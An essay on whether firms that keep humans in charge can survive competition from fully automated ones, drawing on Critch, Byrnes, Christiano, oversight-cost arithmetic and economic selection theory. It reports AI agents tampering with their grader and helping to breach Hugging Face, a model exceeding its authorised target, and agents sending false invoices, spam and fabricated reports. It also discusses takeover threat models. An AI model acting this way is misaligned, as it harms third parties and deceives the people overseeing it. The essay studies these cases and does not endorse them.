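# Whether human-overseen firms can survive competition from fully automated ones

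## What is the argument that competition removes human-run firms?

People still run companies today, even those that depend heavily on software. Managers decide what to make, whom to hire and what to charge, and a board of directors can overrule or dismiss them. AI systems that plan, negotiate and direct staff would make it possible for a company to act without anyone's approval. Some researchers who study the long-term risks of AI expect such companies to drive human-run ones out of business. They argue that people would lose control of the economy gradually, through ordinary competition, without any machine having to seize power.

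A human-run, or *human-overseen*, firm is one in which people can understand, approve, change or stop the important decisions, even if machines do all the work. In a *fully automated firm*, AI makes the operating and management decisions without human approval, even if people own the firm. A factory with nobody on the floor is therefore still human-overseen, as long as its directors can understand what it is doing and stop it.

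### The production web

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, gave an influential version of the argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His story, which he calls the production web, begins with software companies selling "management assistant" tools that read a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff for them, and even settle quarrels, and they hand over nearly all of their own work. Firms that do not automate their decisions "begin to fall behind", which puts strong pressure on the remaining firms to automate too.

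In Critch's story, the most automated firms close deals faster and handle more of them at once. They come to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction, real estate and utilities, until together they need nothing from anyone else. The story ends in human extinction, as the companies use up farmland and drinking water that people need and machines do not. It was still in use in 2025, when *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie, included it as one of two forecasting scenarios, alongside *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress.

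Everything in the story after "begin to fall behind" depends on that step, and Critch gives it one sentence. He does not estimate how large the advantage of automated decisions would be, or how long the slower firms would take to fail. He focuses instead on the structure of the process. He retells the story with engineers automating their jobs before managers do, and again with banks automating themselves to keep up with their customers, and the ending stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach its result whichever people or companies carry out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there even if one member briefly wanders off.

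Critch argues that such a process is probably kept going by a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room. In the production web, that mechanism is competitive pressure. It favours fast production processes and eliminates slow ones, and Critch counts human beings among the slow ones. If he is right, a board that insists on human managers protects very little, because its firm loses ground, another firm takes its place, and the economy ends up just as automated. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level, though he concedes that someone still has to work out what that level is for each industry.

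However, competition may be too weak in some industries to remove human-run firms. Critch accepts that competition probably works differently from one industry to the next. On the related worry that AI companies will undercut each other's safety standards, he cites policy work that found precedents for races to the top and to the middle as well as to the bottom.

### The premises, and who denies which

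Without the story, the argument comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Automating a firm's decisions lowers its costs or makes it faster.
2. Keeping people in control prevents a firm from getting the whole of that gain.
3. Buyers and investors reward the firms that do get it.
4. No rule binds every rival to keep people in control.
5. Therefore human-overseen firms shrink until they no longer matter.

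Premise 1 alone does not put human-overseen firms at a disadvantage, because they can automate too. They can buy the same robots and models as their rivals and dismiss as many workers, but they cannot act without human approval. Their only disadvantage is therefore the *oversight cost*, which is the wages, delay and forgone decisions that human control adds, minus the losses it prevents. The prevented losses could be large. If a human reviewer regularly stops an AI manager from signing ruinous contracts, the oversight cost is negative and premise 2 is false, at least for that firm and for as long as the AI keeps making such mistakes. Trials of AI-run businesses give some idea of how often AIs make such mistakes now.

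Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on how much faster fully automated firms grow. Suppose human-overseen and fully automated firms each hold half of a market, and the human-overseen firms' sales grow more slowly by a constant *g* per year. After *t* years, the ratio of their sales to their rivals' sales is e^(−*gt*). After fifty years, human-overseen firms still hold about 27% of the market if *g* is two percentage points, but less than 1% if it is ten. Both cases satisfy the premises as worded, but only the second resembles Critch's story.

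Most of the familiar objections deny premise 3 or premise 4. One reviewer ranked Critch's post among the most important on its subject but was unconvinced by its assumption that a significant part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. The reviewer pointed out that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automation. Both points cast doubt on premise 3, specifically on *market selection*, the process by which more profitable firms grow and less profitable ones shrink or close. Owners who accept a lower return to keep people in charge weaken the same premise. The reviewer expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these points. That seems fair for a delay of a few years, but less obvious for customers who simply do not want the automated product.

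Some buyers value *human provenance*, the fact that a person made or provided what they are buying. They do not see a machine-made bowl as a cheaper version of the potter's bowl, so a cost advantage does not win them over. Their preference is also a reason to deny premise 3, and a more durable one than sluggish competition, because it does not depend on buyers overlooking a better deal.

Airline pilots illustrate the case against premise 4. As long as aviation law requires pilots in the cockpit, every airline bears the expense, and none can undercut another by flying without them. A job or decision that law reserves for a person is a *mandated human role*. Critch has an answer in the version of his story where banks automate, in which some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose significance. This answer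 works better for rules about where a company may incorporate, because the company can easily move to a neighbouring country. A country has more leverage when it regulates who may fly a plane into its airports, because foreign airlines want to land there too.

### Workers, managers and owners

Protecting the jobs of pilots and potters does not by itself keep humans in control of the companies that employ them. An airline could keep every pilot and let software choose its routes, fares, aircraft and staff. "Human" in "human-run firm" can refer to the workers, the managers or the owners, and much of the disagreement about Critch's story comes from switching between these meanings.

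*Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of the automated company posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the three more clearly than most writing on the subject. It describes one possible future and is expressly not a prediction. In the story, the first companies without human workers appear in 2032, mostly as gimmicks, with human boards acting somewhat like managers and not doing very well. Automated management spreads fast over the next few years, leaving many companies with a human board, human employees for tasks that suit people, and almost no human managers between them. Workers in physical jobs remain until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s. In the same period, many firms whose leaders adopt technology slowly fail because they cannot match their rivals' prices. By 2041 nearly every country still requires human directors, but those directors increasingly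 leave the work to AI.

The story shows that a firm could coherently replace its managers before its warehouse staff, but it is not evidence that firms will. Under the definitions given earlier, a delivery company with ten thousand human couriers is fully automated if an AI makes its decisions and answers to nobody for them. A mine with no human workers is human-overseen if its three directors review its plans and sometimes reject them. Both companies can have human shareholders, so ownership does not determine which kind a firm is. Employment figures are the easiest to find, but they are weak evidence of who controls a firm.

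A human-overseen firm could also become fully automated through a long series of decisions, none of which anybody regarded as giving up control. One reader of *Looking back from 2041* objected that management consists of many tasks and that AI will not master them all at once. Scheduling a project is much easier to hand over than setting a company's strategy, and a small company that cannot afford a project manager may gladly use an automated one that does the job worse than a professional.

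### Byrnes: one willing founder is enough

In 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made an argument that is mostly about new companies, whereas Critch's story is mostly about existing ones that convert or fail. Byrnes asks whether AIs will eventually found and run almost all companies, then considers the usual reasons for answering no.

Byrnes thinks AI could eventually run companies better than the best humans can. He doesn't expect this of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, but he thinks more capable kinds of AI are possible, and he takes the human brain as proof that a physical system can do the job. He doubts that AI would only match a good chief executive, since it could put in the equivalent of 240 hours of thought a day. He adds that matching one would be enough anyway, because competent executives are scarce, whereas the owner of equally skilled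 software could run as many copies as there are chips, and then buy more chips. He also argues that founders could evade laws against AI-run companies, for example by having a human frontman sign the papers.

Byrnes responds to the objection that most entrepreneurs may prefer to make their own decisions and ask an AI for advice. He would like that to be true, but he imagines one person who decides to launch 100,000 businesses at once instead of building one great one. This person's conglomerate, "Everything, Inc.", uses AIs to find business opportunities and then set up, staff and run tens of thousands of ventures, from desert solar-cell factories to a gas station in Hoboken. The profits buy chips to run more AIs, which start more companies. Byrnes calls the example a caricature and says the real process could be slower and involve many founders.

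This version relies on a weaker form of premise 3. Even widespread restraint among existing owners cannot prevent the outcome if one well-funded person does not share it. Critch describes a similar, fast variant in which programmers use free bargaining software to set up new automated organisations, which have deals with almost every major company within 150 days.

Byrnes's founder example, though, shows that fully automated firms would come to exist and could grow very large, not that human-overseen firms would disappear. A bakery whose owner makes all the decisions could see its share of a fast-growing economy fall a hundredfold without losing a customer. For the bakery to close, automated firms have to take its customers or outbid it for something it needs, such as its premises or electricity. The founder also needs buyers and a government that lets the conglomerate keep growing, so the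 argument still depends on premise 4 and half of premise 3.

One reader thought that a system built on today's language models could already make better decisions than a human management hierarchy, largely because it would avoid the misaligned incentives that distort judgement in big organisations. But the same reader expected a very good human chief executive with AI managers to outperform AI managers alone for a long time. If so, premise 2 fails at the very top of the firm, where control matters most. Byrnes would presumably answer that this period ends when AI surpasses the best executives, but nobody in the exchange estimates when that would be.

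Byrnes does not forecast an economy of AI-run companies, because he thinks AIs are more likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity and then have no use for companies as people know them. He uses the question to unsettle readers who assume that people will remain the main actors by default.

### Christiano: an automated firm can still serve its owners

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their users or owners want), accepted most of the economics when he commented on Critch's post in 2021, but he questioned how it would lead to human ruin. He wrote that a company whose AI is aligned with its shareholders will also be fully automated, join the same network of trades, and produce about as efficiently as any other. He asked at what point such a company would start to use its resources against its owners' interests. In his view, competition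 may well dictate how firms produce and invest, but it does not dictate what society does with the proceeds.

Christiano also considered the reply that firms that pay anything out to people will lose to firms that reinvest everything. He thought owners would have to sacrifice very little efficiency to preserve human values, even over cosmological spans of time. He also saw no reason why an aligned chief executive who noticed that things were going badly for everyone would not tell the board.

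Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that small shortfalls compound: 1 raised to the millionth power is still 1, but 0.9999 raised to the same power is practically zero. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first meets the directors regularly, and they correct its course. The directors come to see these meetings as slow and bureaucratic, and as a reason why rivals are getting ahead, so they tell the AI to hold fewer of them. The AI may warn them that its decisions will suit them less well, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all boards stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch cites antitrust law as one obstacle. He agreed with Christiano that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run, but worried that early on, owners who care only about acquiring more might gain a decisive lead.

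The compounding example assumes that nobody repairs the errors along the way, but an AI that wants to serve its owners has some reason to repair them. Critch knows this but doubts that the tendency is strong enough. His account of the boardroom is harder to dismiss because it requires only that each director make a defensible choice, without any malice or malfunction. Christiano was not persuaded, because the systems in the story know they could do much better for their owners and do not care. He considered such systems very misaligned, and held that the scenario is dangerous exactly to the extent that they are misaligned. He did not find the scenario as a whole far-fetched, though. That spring he published his own story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021), in which he called Critch's similar in many ways.

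If Christiano is right, the survival of human-overseen firms matters less than Critch's story suggests. People could lose every management job in the economy and still direct its output through the companies they own. The loss would fall on managers and on everyone who owns no shares, since an AI that faithfully serves shareholders has no obligation to anyone else. But his reply depends on alignment working and on owners being able to tell that it works. Until they can, their main way of finding out is to approve and stop decisions, which Critch argues competition pushes them to give up. To be useful, human-overseen firms might therefore need to last only until owners have another way to check that an automated firm is serving them.

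## What does it cost a firm to keep humans in charge?

The cost of oversight includes wages, delay, decisions the firm never makes, and the profit it loses when a reviewer wrongly blocks a good machine decision. The net cost is this total minus the losses that review prevents.

The cost of human review appears on the payroll, but the savings are much harder to see because they come from bad contracts the firm never signed and fines it never paid. This makes the review budget easier to cut than to defend, so firms may give up review earlier than is good for them.

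### When review pays

In the simplest case, a person checks every decision an AI manager makes before it takes effect. Suppose that a share *e* of the decisions contain a costly error, that the reviewer catches an error with probability *q*, that each uncaught error costs the firm *L*, and that one review costs *C*. Review then saves *e* × *q* × *L* per decision on average, so it pays when

*e* × *q* × *L* > *C*

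A reviewer who earns $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on each decision costs $10 per decision. If she catches 80% of errors and each uncaught error costs $5,000, review saves the firm money when more than 1 decision in 400 contains an error, because 1/400 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $10. Each review prevents an average of $40 in losses if 1 decision in 100 contains an error, but only $4 if the rate is 1 in 1,000, in which case the firm would be better off without her because the review costs more than it saves.

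Delay makes review harder to justify. If holding up a decision costs the firm $20 on average, perhaps because suppliers' offers sometimes expire, each review has to save $30, and review loses money once fewer than 1 in 133 decisions are wrong. If the reviewer also blocks 2% of good decisions, worth $200 each, the firm loses almost another $4 per decision, which raises the break-even error rate to about 1 in 118.

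| Loss from one uncaught error | Break-even error rate, $10 review | Break-even error rate, $10 review and $20 delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 13 |
| $5,000 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 133 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 1,333 |
| $50 million | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 1.3 million |

The delay depends on how busy the reviewers are. A reviewer who takes ten minutes per decision can check six an hour. If *a* decisions arrive per hour, the average approval time in the simplest textbook queue model is 1/(6 − *a*) hours, including the review itself. That is 20 minutes with three arrivals an hour and 100 minutes with 5.4. With six or more, the queue grows without end. A firm therefore has to leave its reviewers idle for part of the day or let some decisions lapse.

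An AI that proposes sixty decisions an hour needs more than ten such reviewers. The firm will hire them if an average decision earns more than it costs to check. Forgone decisions are a serious problem mainly when the firm cannot hire more reviewers because only one founder or chief executive has the judgement it needs.

A firm can also review fewer decisions. Reviewing all of an AI manager's 1,000 daily decisions would cost $10,000 a day, but reviewing the twenty with the most at stake would cost $200. The firm would still be human-overseen, since people would control the important decisions. They could also approve a policy, such as a range of prices, and let the AI apply it. Both methods fail if small decisions add up to a large loss, or if the AI misjudges which decisions are important.

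Software can also do some of the checking. If an automated check removes half the errors for a few cents, the human reviewer can catch only the other half, and she is no longer worth her wages once the AI's error rate before that check falls below 1 in 200. Better automated checking can therefore replace human reviewers even if the AI managers do not improve.

The remaining cost hurts a firm more when its transactions are small. The *cost gap* is the ratio of a human-overseen firm's unit cost to that of its fully automated rival. Where errors are so rare that review saves almost nothing, a $10 review adds 1% to the cost of a $1,000 order, a cost gap of 1.01. On a $20 order, the gap is 1.5. A shipyard could afford to have a person approve every contract, but an online shop that resets thousands of prices a day could not afford to have a person approve each one.

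### Errors that could ruin the firm

Human review can still be worth paying for when errors are rare but very expensive. If an error would cost $50 million, a ten-dollar review of each decision pays for itself even if the AI makes such an error only once in two million decisions.

A firm is unlikely to learn from experience that an AI's error rate is extremely low. After *n* decisions without an error, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*. It needs about 1,200 correct decisions in a row to show that the rate is under 1 in 400, and about 12 million to show that it is under 1 in 4 million. Someone also has to check each decision. At $10 per check, that would cost $12,000 in the first case and $120 million in the second.

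Some errors would bankrupt the firm. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. About 31% of such firms would fail within a year. Reviewers who caught 80% of the errors would reduce that to 7% at a cost of $3.65 million a year, which would pay off for a firm worth more than about $15.5 million. In most months, though, firms without reviewers would report higher profits and could use them to take customers from firms with reviewers, which would have to survive that competition until their rivals failed.

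Owners have less reason to prevent losses that fall on somebody else. In July 2026, an accident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, harmed another company. During a test of what OpenAI's models could do, roughly 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts that about 700 of them helped break into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11–13, but the company did not find out until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out.

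Nobody could have spent ten minutes reviewing each step that 1,200 agents took. A person watching the whole run, with the authority to stop it, would have cost far less, provided they could tell what the agents were doing. But if Hugging Face bears the damage and OpenAI pays the watcher, the break-even rule leads OpenAI to use too low a value for *L*. Liability law or a public scandal can partly correct this.

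Newer models may need less supervision. In a test by OpenAI, its model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public product's safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while the later GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but it may not carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI also ran the test on its own models, and even a few hundred trials without a failure would not rule out an error rate of 1 in 400.

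### How AI-run businesses have performed

The most direct evidence of how often AI managers make mistakes comes from small businesses that researchers and journalists have let them run. An early one was Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs had Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and people restocked the shelves. By Anthropic's account, the shop's worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800 in roughly a month, partly because Claude sold goods below cost and gave discounts to customers who asked. Anthropic later reported that newer models and stricter procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, had largely ended the losses.

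Customers were also a risk. *Wall Street Journal* reporters bankrupted another AI-run vending machine by manipulating the agent into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Andon Labs then opened a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco on April 1, 2026. It gave a Claude-based agent, Luna, $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. The rent was $7,500 a month, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Luna picked the merchandise and held about twenty job interviews. It charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. After five months, just over $60,000 of the budget was left. The shop had taken about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for the use of Claude, as etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported. The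 AI manager therefore cost about as much as the shop took in, before any rent, wages or stock.

Five months' rent at that address comes to $37,500, nearly twice the sales, so a human manager might have failed there too. Andon Labs did not run a second shop under a human manager for comparison. The shop also cannot go out of business in the ordinary way, because its rent and operations were covered for three years, according to its store lead in Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

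Fortune (2026) reported that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes its businesses as having no human "decision-makers". In practice, people helped a good deal. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of its own attendance policy and did not act for months. The lab finally prompted the agent to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and human staff reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. He also said the lab would overrule an illegal or unethical decision, and etailment reported that the lab had already intervened several times because Luna neglected labour law. Andon Market is therefore a human-overseen firm with an AI manager, by the definition given earlier.

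Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 with an AI agent called Mona, which ran at first on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity, outdoor seating permits and wholesaler accounts, and people made the coffee. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the café took 44,000 Swedish kronor in its first two weeks, but that Mona also emailed city regulators in the names of two employees. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by May 12 the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget, some of it on setup. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves and, according to an Andon Labs account quoted by Willison (2026), ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. A member of the lab's staff blamed the model's limited memory, which made it lose track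 of earlier orders.

By November, Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model, but the café was still losing money. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and running Mona often cost as much as the day's takings or more (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). A barista gave one explanation in Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI*. Over the summer, Mona had stopped ordering fresh food because pastries were going to waste. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left. The baristas could see this every day, but Mona placed the orders. Giving a barista ten minutes and the power to overrule Mona would probably have been the best investment the café could make.

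AI managers do better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored by the money it has at the end. According to Epoch AI, the simulation includes adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, which the model handles without human help. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937 and GPT-5.6 Sol with $9,619. Models have become better at keeping a business going over a long period, but a simulation cannot test whether real customers would buy anything.

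The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* from late 2026, does test that by having AI models think up businesses and run them in the real world with real money. The results on display range from an $18 loss with no sales to a $503 loss for a printer of same-day funeral programmes that made two sales. According to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), which consists of machine-written summaries, none of the fifteen businesses made a profit in 77 hours. Few human founders would do so in that time either. The summaries put the average loss at $89 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which spent nothing on advertising and sold nothing, and at $203 for Claude Fable 5.2, which brought in $698 in total.

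The short trials show more about how models behave than about whether they can make a profit. In September 2026, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* reported on seven models that each had a computer, $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing and spent nearly $3,200, mostly on fees for running the models. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers and sent them spam. The researchers voided the invoices and shut down the accounts. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier Bottleneck Labs trial in which the model had an existing phone app to promote. In 24 hours its cash fell from $350 to $250.50, and the app went from 61 users to 66. The lab admired the model's engineering but did not continue the trial for a second day.

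An ordinary company could be prosecuted for false invoices, and a reviewer would need only a minute to stop them, so overseeing these agents would have saved more money than it cost.

### The time it takes to check

In *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, Rock-Torcivia (2026) describes HurumoAI, a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff founded with AI agents in nearly every post, including co-chief executive. In a highly structured setting, the agents produced a working prototype of an app within three months. By May 2026 it had some users but had earned nothing. Ratliff estimated that 10% of what the agents told him was made up. One gave a detailed report of a 40% improvement in the app's performance on phones when no development had taken place. The agents also rarely kept work going unless he prompted them. Being the only human executive made more work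 for Ratliff, because he had to find out which results were real.

If one report in ten is false and a reviewer catches 80% of the false ones, a $10 review pays whenever believing a false report would cost more than $125. Models are even less reliable on longer assignments. In GDPx, a test the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, the best model completed only 12% of professional tasks with a default limit of eight hours, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. At an 88% failure rate, with a reviewer who still catches 80% of failures, an hour of review at $60 pays if acting on a failed piece of work would cost more than about $85.

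Some founders report far better results, and they are still in charge of their companies. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) describes two founders in Helsinki whose AI agent is coordinating the construction of a laboratory on a budget of about $500,000, which includes buying instruments and instructing contractors. It also mentions a start-up with no employees that has a drug in animal testing. Another founder said his company had completed eighteen months' worth of development in three months. These are anecdotes from people with companies to promote, but they suggest that a firm can shed nearly all its staff and still have a human in charge. Such a firm would gain most of the savings from automation.

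The person at the top then becomes the bottleneck. Founders still have to check their agents' work, correct mistakes and assign new tasks, and automation sometimes leaves them with more decisions to make than before, according to Inc. Russia. This bottleneck matters more as AI gets faster. Suppose that human approval takes up 10% of the time a project needs today, and that AI does the rest ten times as fast. The project then finishes about 5.3 times as fast as before, while a rival that has also automated approval finishes ten times as fast. If AI works a hundred times as fast, the human-overseen firm reaches about 9.2 times its old speed and its rival reaches a hundred. However fast AI gets, the first firm can never exceed ten times its old speed unless people approve less or approve faster. If trading partners refuse to wait, it can lose the whole contract.

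Even when people do check an AI's decisions, they may not improve them. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to improve on the people's results when they were better than the AI, and to fall short of the AI's results when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, where people presumably overrode good advice or accepted bad advice.

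The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before the models that ran the shop and the café existed. If this pattern holds, the human contribution should get worse as the AI gets stronger. But most experiments of this kind count every mistake equally. A reviewer who wrongly blocks ten small purchases but stops one fraudulent invoice scores poorly on accuracy, yet has still saved the firm money. Firms can also limit the damage by narrowing the reviewer's job, for example to stopping only decisions that could cause large or irreversible losses.

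### What a fully automated rival might gain

Predictions that human oversight will become unaffordable assume AI far more capable than Luna or Mona. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines AI that can do almost anything a person can. A firm could then make as many copies of its best engineer, or of an entire successful team, as it had computers to run. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive, and a central version could absorb what every copy had learned. The firm could spend billions of dollars' worth of computing on a single strategic decision. Because such a firm is software, it could also copy itself, including its culture, into a new industry. Patel, a podcaster who developed the essay with two researchers, is only "25% sure" that it roughly describes how these firms will work.

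The consultancy BCG makes a more conventional forecast. Its example is an imaginary insurer with no employees, premiums 50% below its competitors' and claims settled in minutes. BCG expects AI-only firms to save on wages, offices and human resources departments, serve customers around the clock and change strategy every week instead of every year. It acknowledges that no true AI-only firm existed when it wrote, and that such firms might be five or fifteen years away. AI agents still had trouble coordinating with one another, robots could not do much of the physical work, and no country's law let an AI lead a company or sign contracts.

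Both forecasts compare the automated firm with a present-day company full of human staff. A human-overseen firm could copy the same engineers, pool what they learn and settle claims in minutes under rules that people had approved. Its board could meet every week to consider changing strategy. But it could not act without people's prior approval, or in ways that nobody on the board could understand.

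The second limit may be more expensive. Patel himself expects a severe problem because AI managers would know everything about the firm and outside shareholders would know roughly nothing. As a firm gets more complicated, each review takes longer and is less likely to catch an error. If a review takes an hour instead of ten minutes and catches 20% of errors instead of 80%, the break-even error rate in the $5,000 example rises from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 17. Review could then cost more than it saves while the AI was still making many mistakes.

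### How much independence survives as AI improves

Lo and Zhao model a similar process over generations. The model is about human populations rather than firms. People either maintain the ability to manage without AI, which reduces their reproduction by a fraction *c*, or rely on AI completely. In each generation there is a probability *p* of an AI failure in which only the independent people reproduce. If a share *f* of a population is independent, its long-run growth rate is

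*p* log[*f*(1 − *c*)] + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*)

Growth is fastest where the slope of this expression is zero, which gives *f* = *p*/*c*, up to a maximum of 1. If independence reduces fitness by 30% and failures occur in 3% of generations, natural selection favours a population in which 10% are independent. If failures become ten times rarer, the independent share falls to 1%. It never reaches zero while any risk remains, because a population with no independent members would die out in the first failure.

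Even so, the surviving share may be too small to keep AI under control. Lo and Zhao assume that people can restrain AI only in proportion to their own independence. In one of their examples, obedient AI outgrows self-serving AI only if at least 40% of people are independent. With a 30% cost, that requires failures in at least 12% of generations. If AI becomes reliable enough to fail less often than that, people can lose control without deciding to give it up.

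In an economy of firms, *f* could stand for the share of companies able to operate when AI fails, though the comparison is loose. A real failure would seldom destroy every firm that depended on AI, since many could borrow, claim on insurance or wait for a repair, so selection would favour even less independence than it does in the model. The people in a company might also approve every important decision and still be unable to run it for a day without its software. Lo and Zhao conclude that keeping stronger control may require institutions that preserve more human independence than selection would.

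## Does competition eliminate less efficient firms?

Real markets eliminate less efficient firms more slowly and less reliably than Critch's production web scenario, in which human-overseen firms fall behind their automated rivals and soon become irrelevant. In nearly every industry that economists have measured, efficient producers share the market with others that produce far less from the same labour and materials. Whether human-overseen firms survive therefore depends on the size of their cost disadvantage and on how much a disadvantage of that size hurts a firm in its market.

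### The theory of market selection

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, gave the classic account of market selection. He proposed that economists study which firms survive, whatever their managers intended, instead of assuming that firms maximise profit, as textbooks of his day did. He argued that nobody can knowingly maximise profit when every choice has a range of possible results.

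Armen Alchian illustrated how selection can work without foresight by imagining thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long every car still moving is on that road. He applied the same reasoning to a rise in wages after which every businessman reports that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happened to use less labour per machine now have lower costs than their competitors and survive more often, so the average surviving firm uses less labour than before. Human approval could disappear in the same way, without any board concluding that oversight was wasteful, as long as firms with less of it survived more often.

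For a firm to survive, however, Alchian requires only that it make a profit, not the largest possible one, and that it be better than its actual competitors, "even if all the competitors loaf". Human-overseen firms could last indefinitely in an industry that no fully automated firm has entered, or in one where the automated firms waste as much money in other ways as human oversight costs.

He also allowed that luck could play a large part in which firms survive. In an example he took from the mathematician Émile Borel, a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company's age is therefore weak evidence that it does anything well, unless one knows how many similar companies started out. The same problem weakens the use of century-old family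 firms as proof that human management can compete.

Milton Friedman made a stronger claim than Alchian's in 1953. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) recounts his argument that natural selection among firms lets economists treat the survivors as if they maximised profit. In his account, a firm that doesn't maximise profit loses resources and can continue only if outsiders supply more. Critch's story needs something close to Friedman's claim, because under Alchian's, a human-overseen firm with moderately higher costs could still make enough profit to survive.

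The economist Sidney Winter tested Friedman's reasoning in his 1964 doctoral dissertation, using simple models of an industry in which firms grow and shrink. He recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (Winter, 2016) that Friedman's conclusion depended on several unstated assumptions. In *Competition and Selection* (Winter, 1987), he called the selection argument a "crutch" for standard economic theory. But *Optimisation and Evolution* (Hodgson, 1994) describes Winter's critique as an attempt to identify the circumstances in which profit-maximisers would win.

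Winter and Richard Nelson later described one such set of conditions. In their model, prices stay fixed, every firm can use the same technology, and firms expand by reinvesting what they earn. Profit-maximisers then grow fastest and take over. Blume and Easley's survey shows that this result easily fails when the conditions change.

In a model of this kind, a firm's growth depends on how much it reinvests as well as how much it earns. A human-overseen firm that earns 8% on its capital and reinvests all its earnings grows faster than an automated firm that earns 12% and pays half to its shareholders. Prices also change as firms expand, and this can alter which firms are profitable. Blume and Easley found in earlier work that inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones for this reason. For example, automated firms that all expand at once might bid up the price of electricity and chips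 until their advantage shrinks.

A firm's survival also depends on how it handles risk. In 1999 work described in the survey, Dutta and Radner studied firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay. Such a firm keeps only a limited reserve, which a long enough run of losses can exhaust. The rules that give a firm the best chance of surviving therefore differ from those that maximise its expected profit. Human review of potentially ruinous decisions could be one of the rules that help a firm survive.

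### How unequal competitors are

Economists usually compare producers by *total factor productivity*, the output a producer gets from a given combination of labour, capital and materials. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) surveys the measurements. Syverson's own research ranked American manufacturing plants within narrowly defined industries, such as saw blade manufacturing, his example in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson, 2012). On average, the plant at the 90th percentile of its industry made 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In an industry where this gap was one standard deviation wider than average, the ratio was about 2.3.

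If both plants pay the same prices for their inputs, the weaker plant's unit cost is 1.92 times the stronger one's. In the earlier example, an online shop that paid $10 for human review of each $20 order had a cost gap of 1.5, which is a serious handicap but not an unusual one by the standards of American manufacturing.

Syverson also reports that Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found larger gaps in China and India, where the average ratios between the same percentiles were above 5 to 1. They estimated that manufacturing productivity would rise by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India if labour and capital moved to better plants as readily as they do in the United States. Their results suggest that a fivefold gap can exist within an industry when better producers are kept from expanding, for example by regulation or favouritism in lending.

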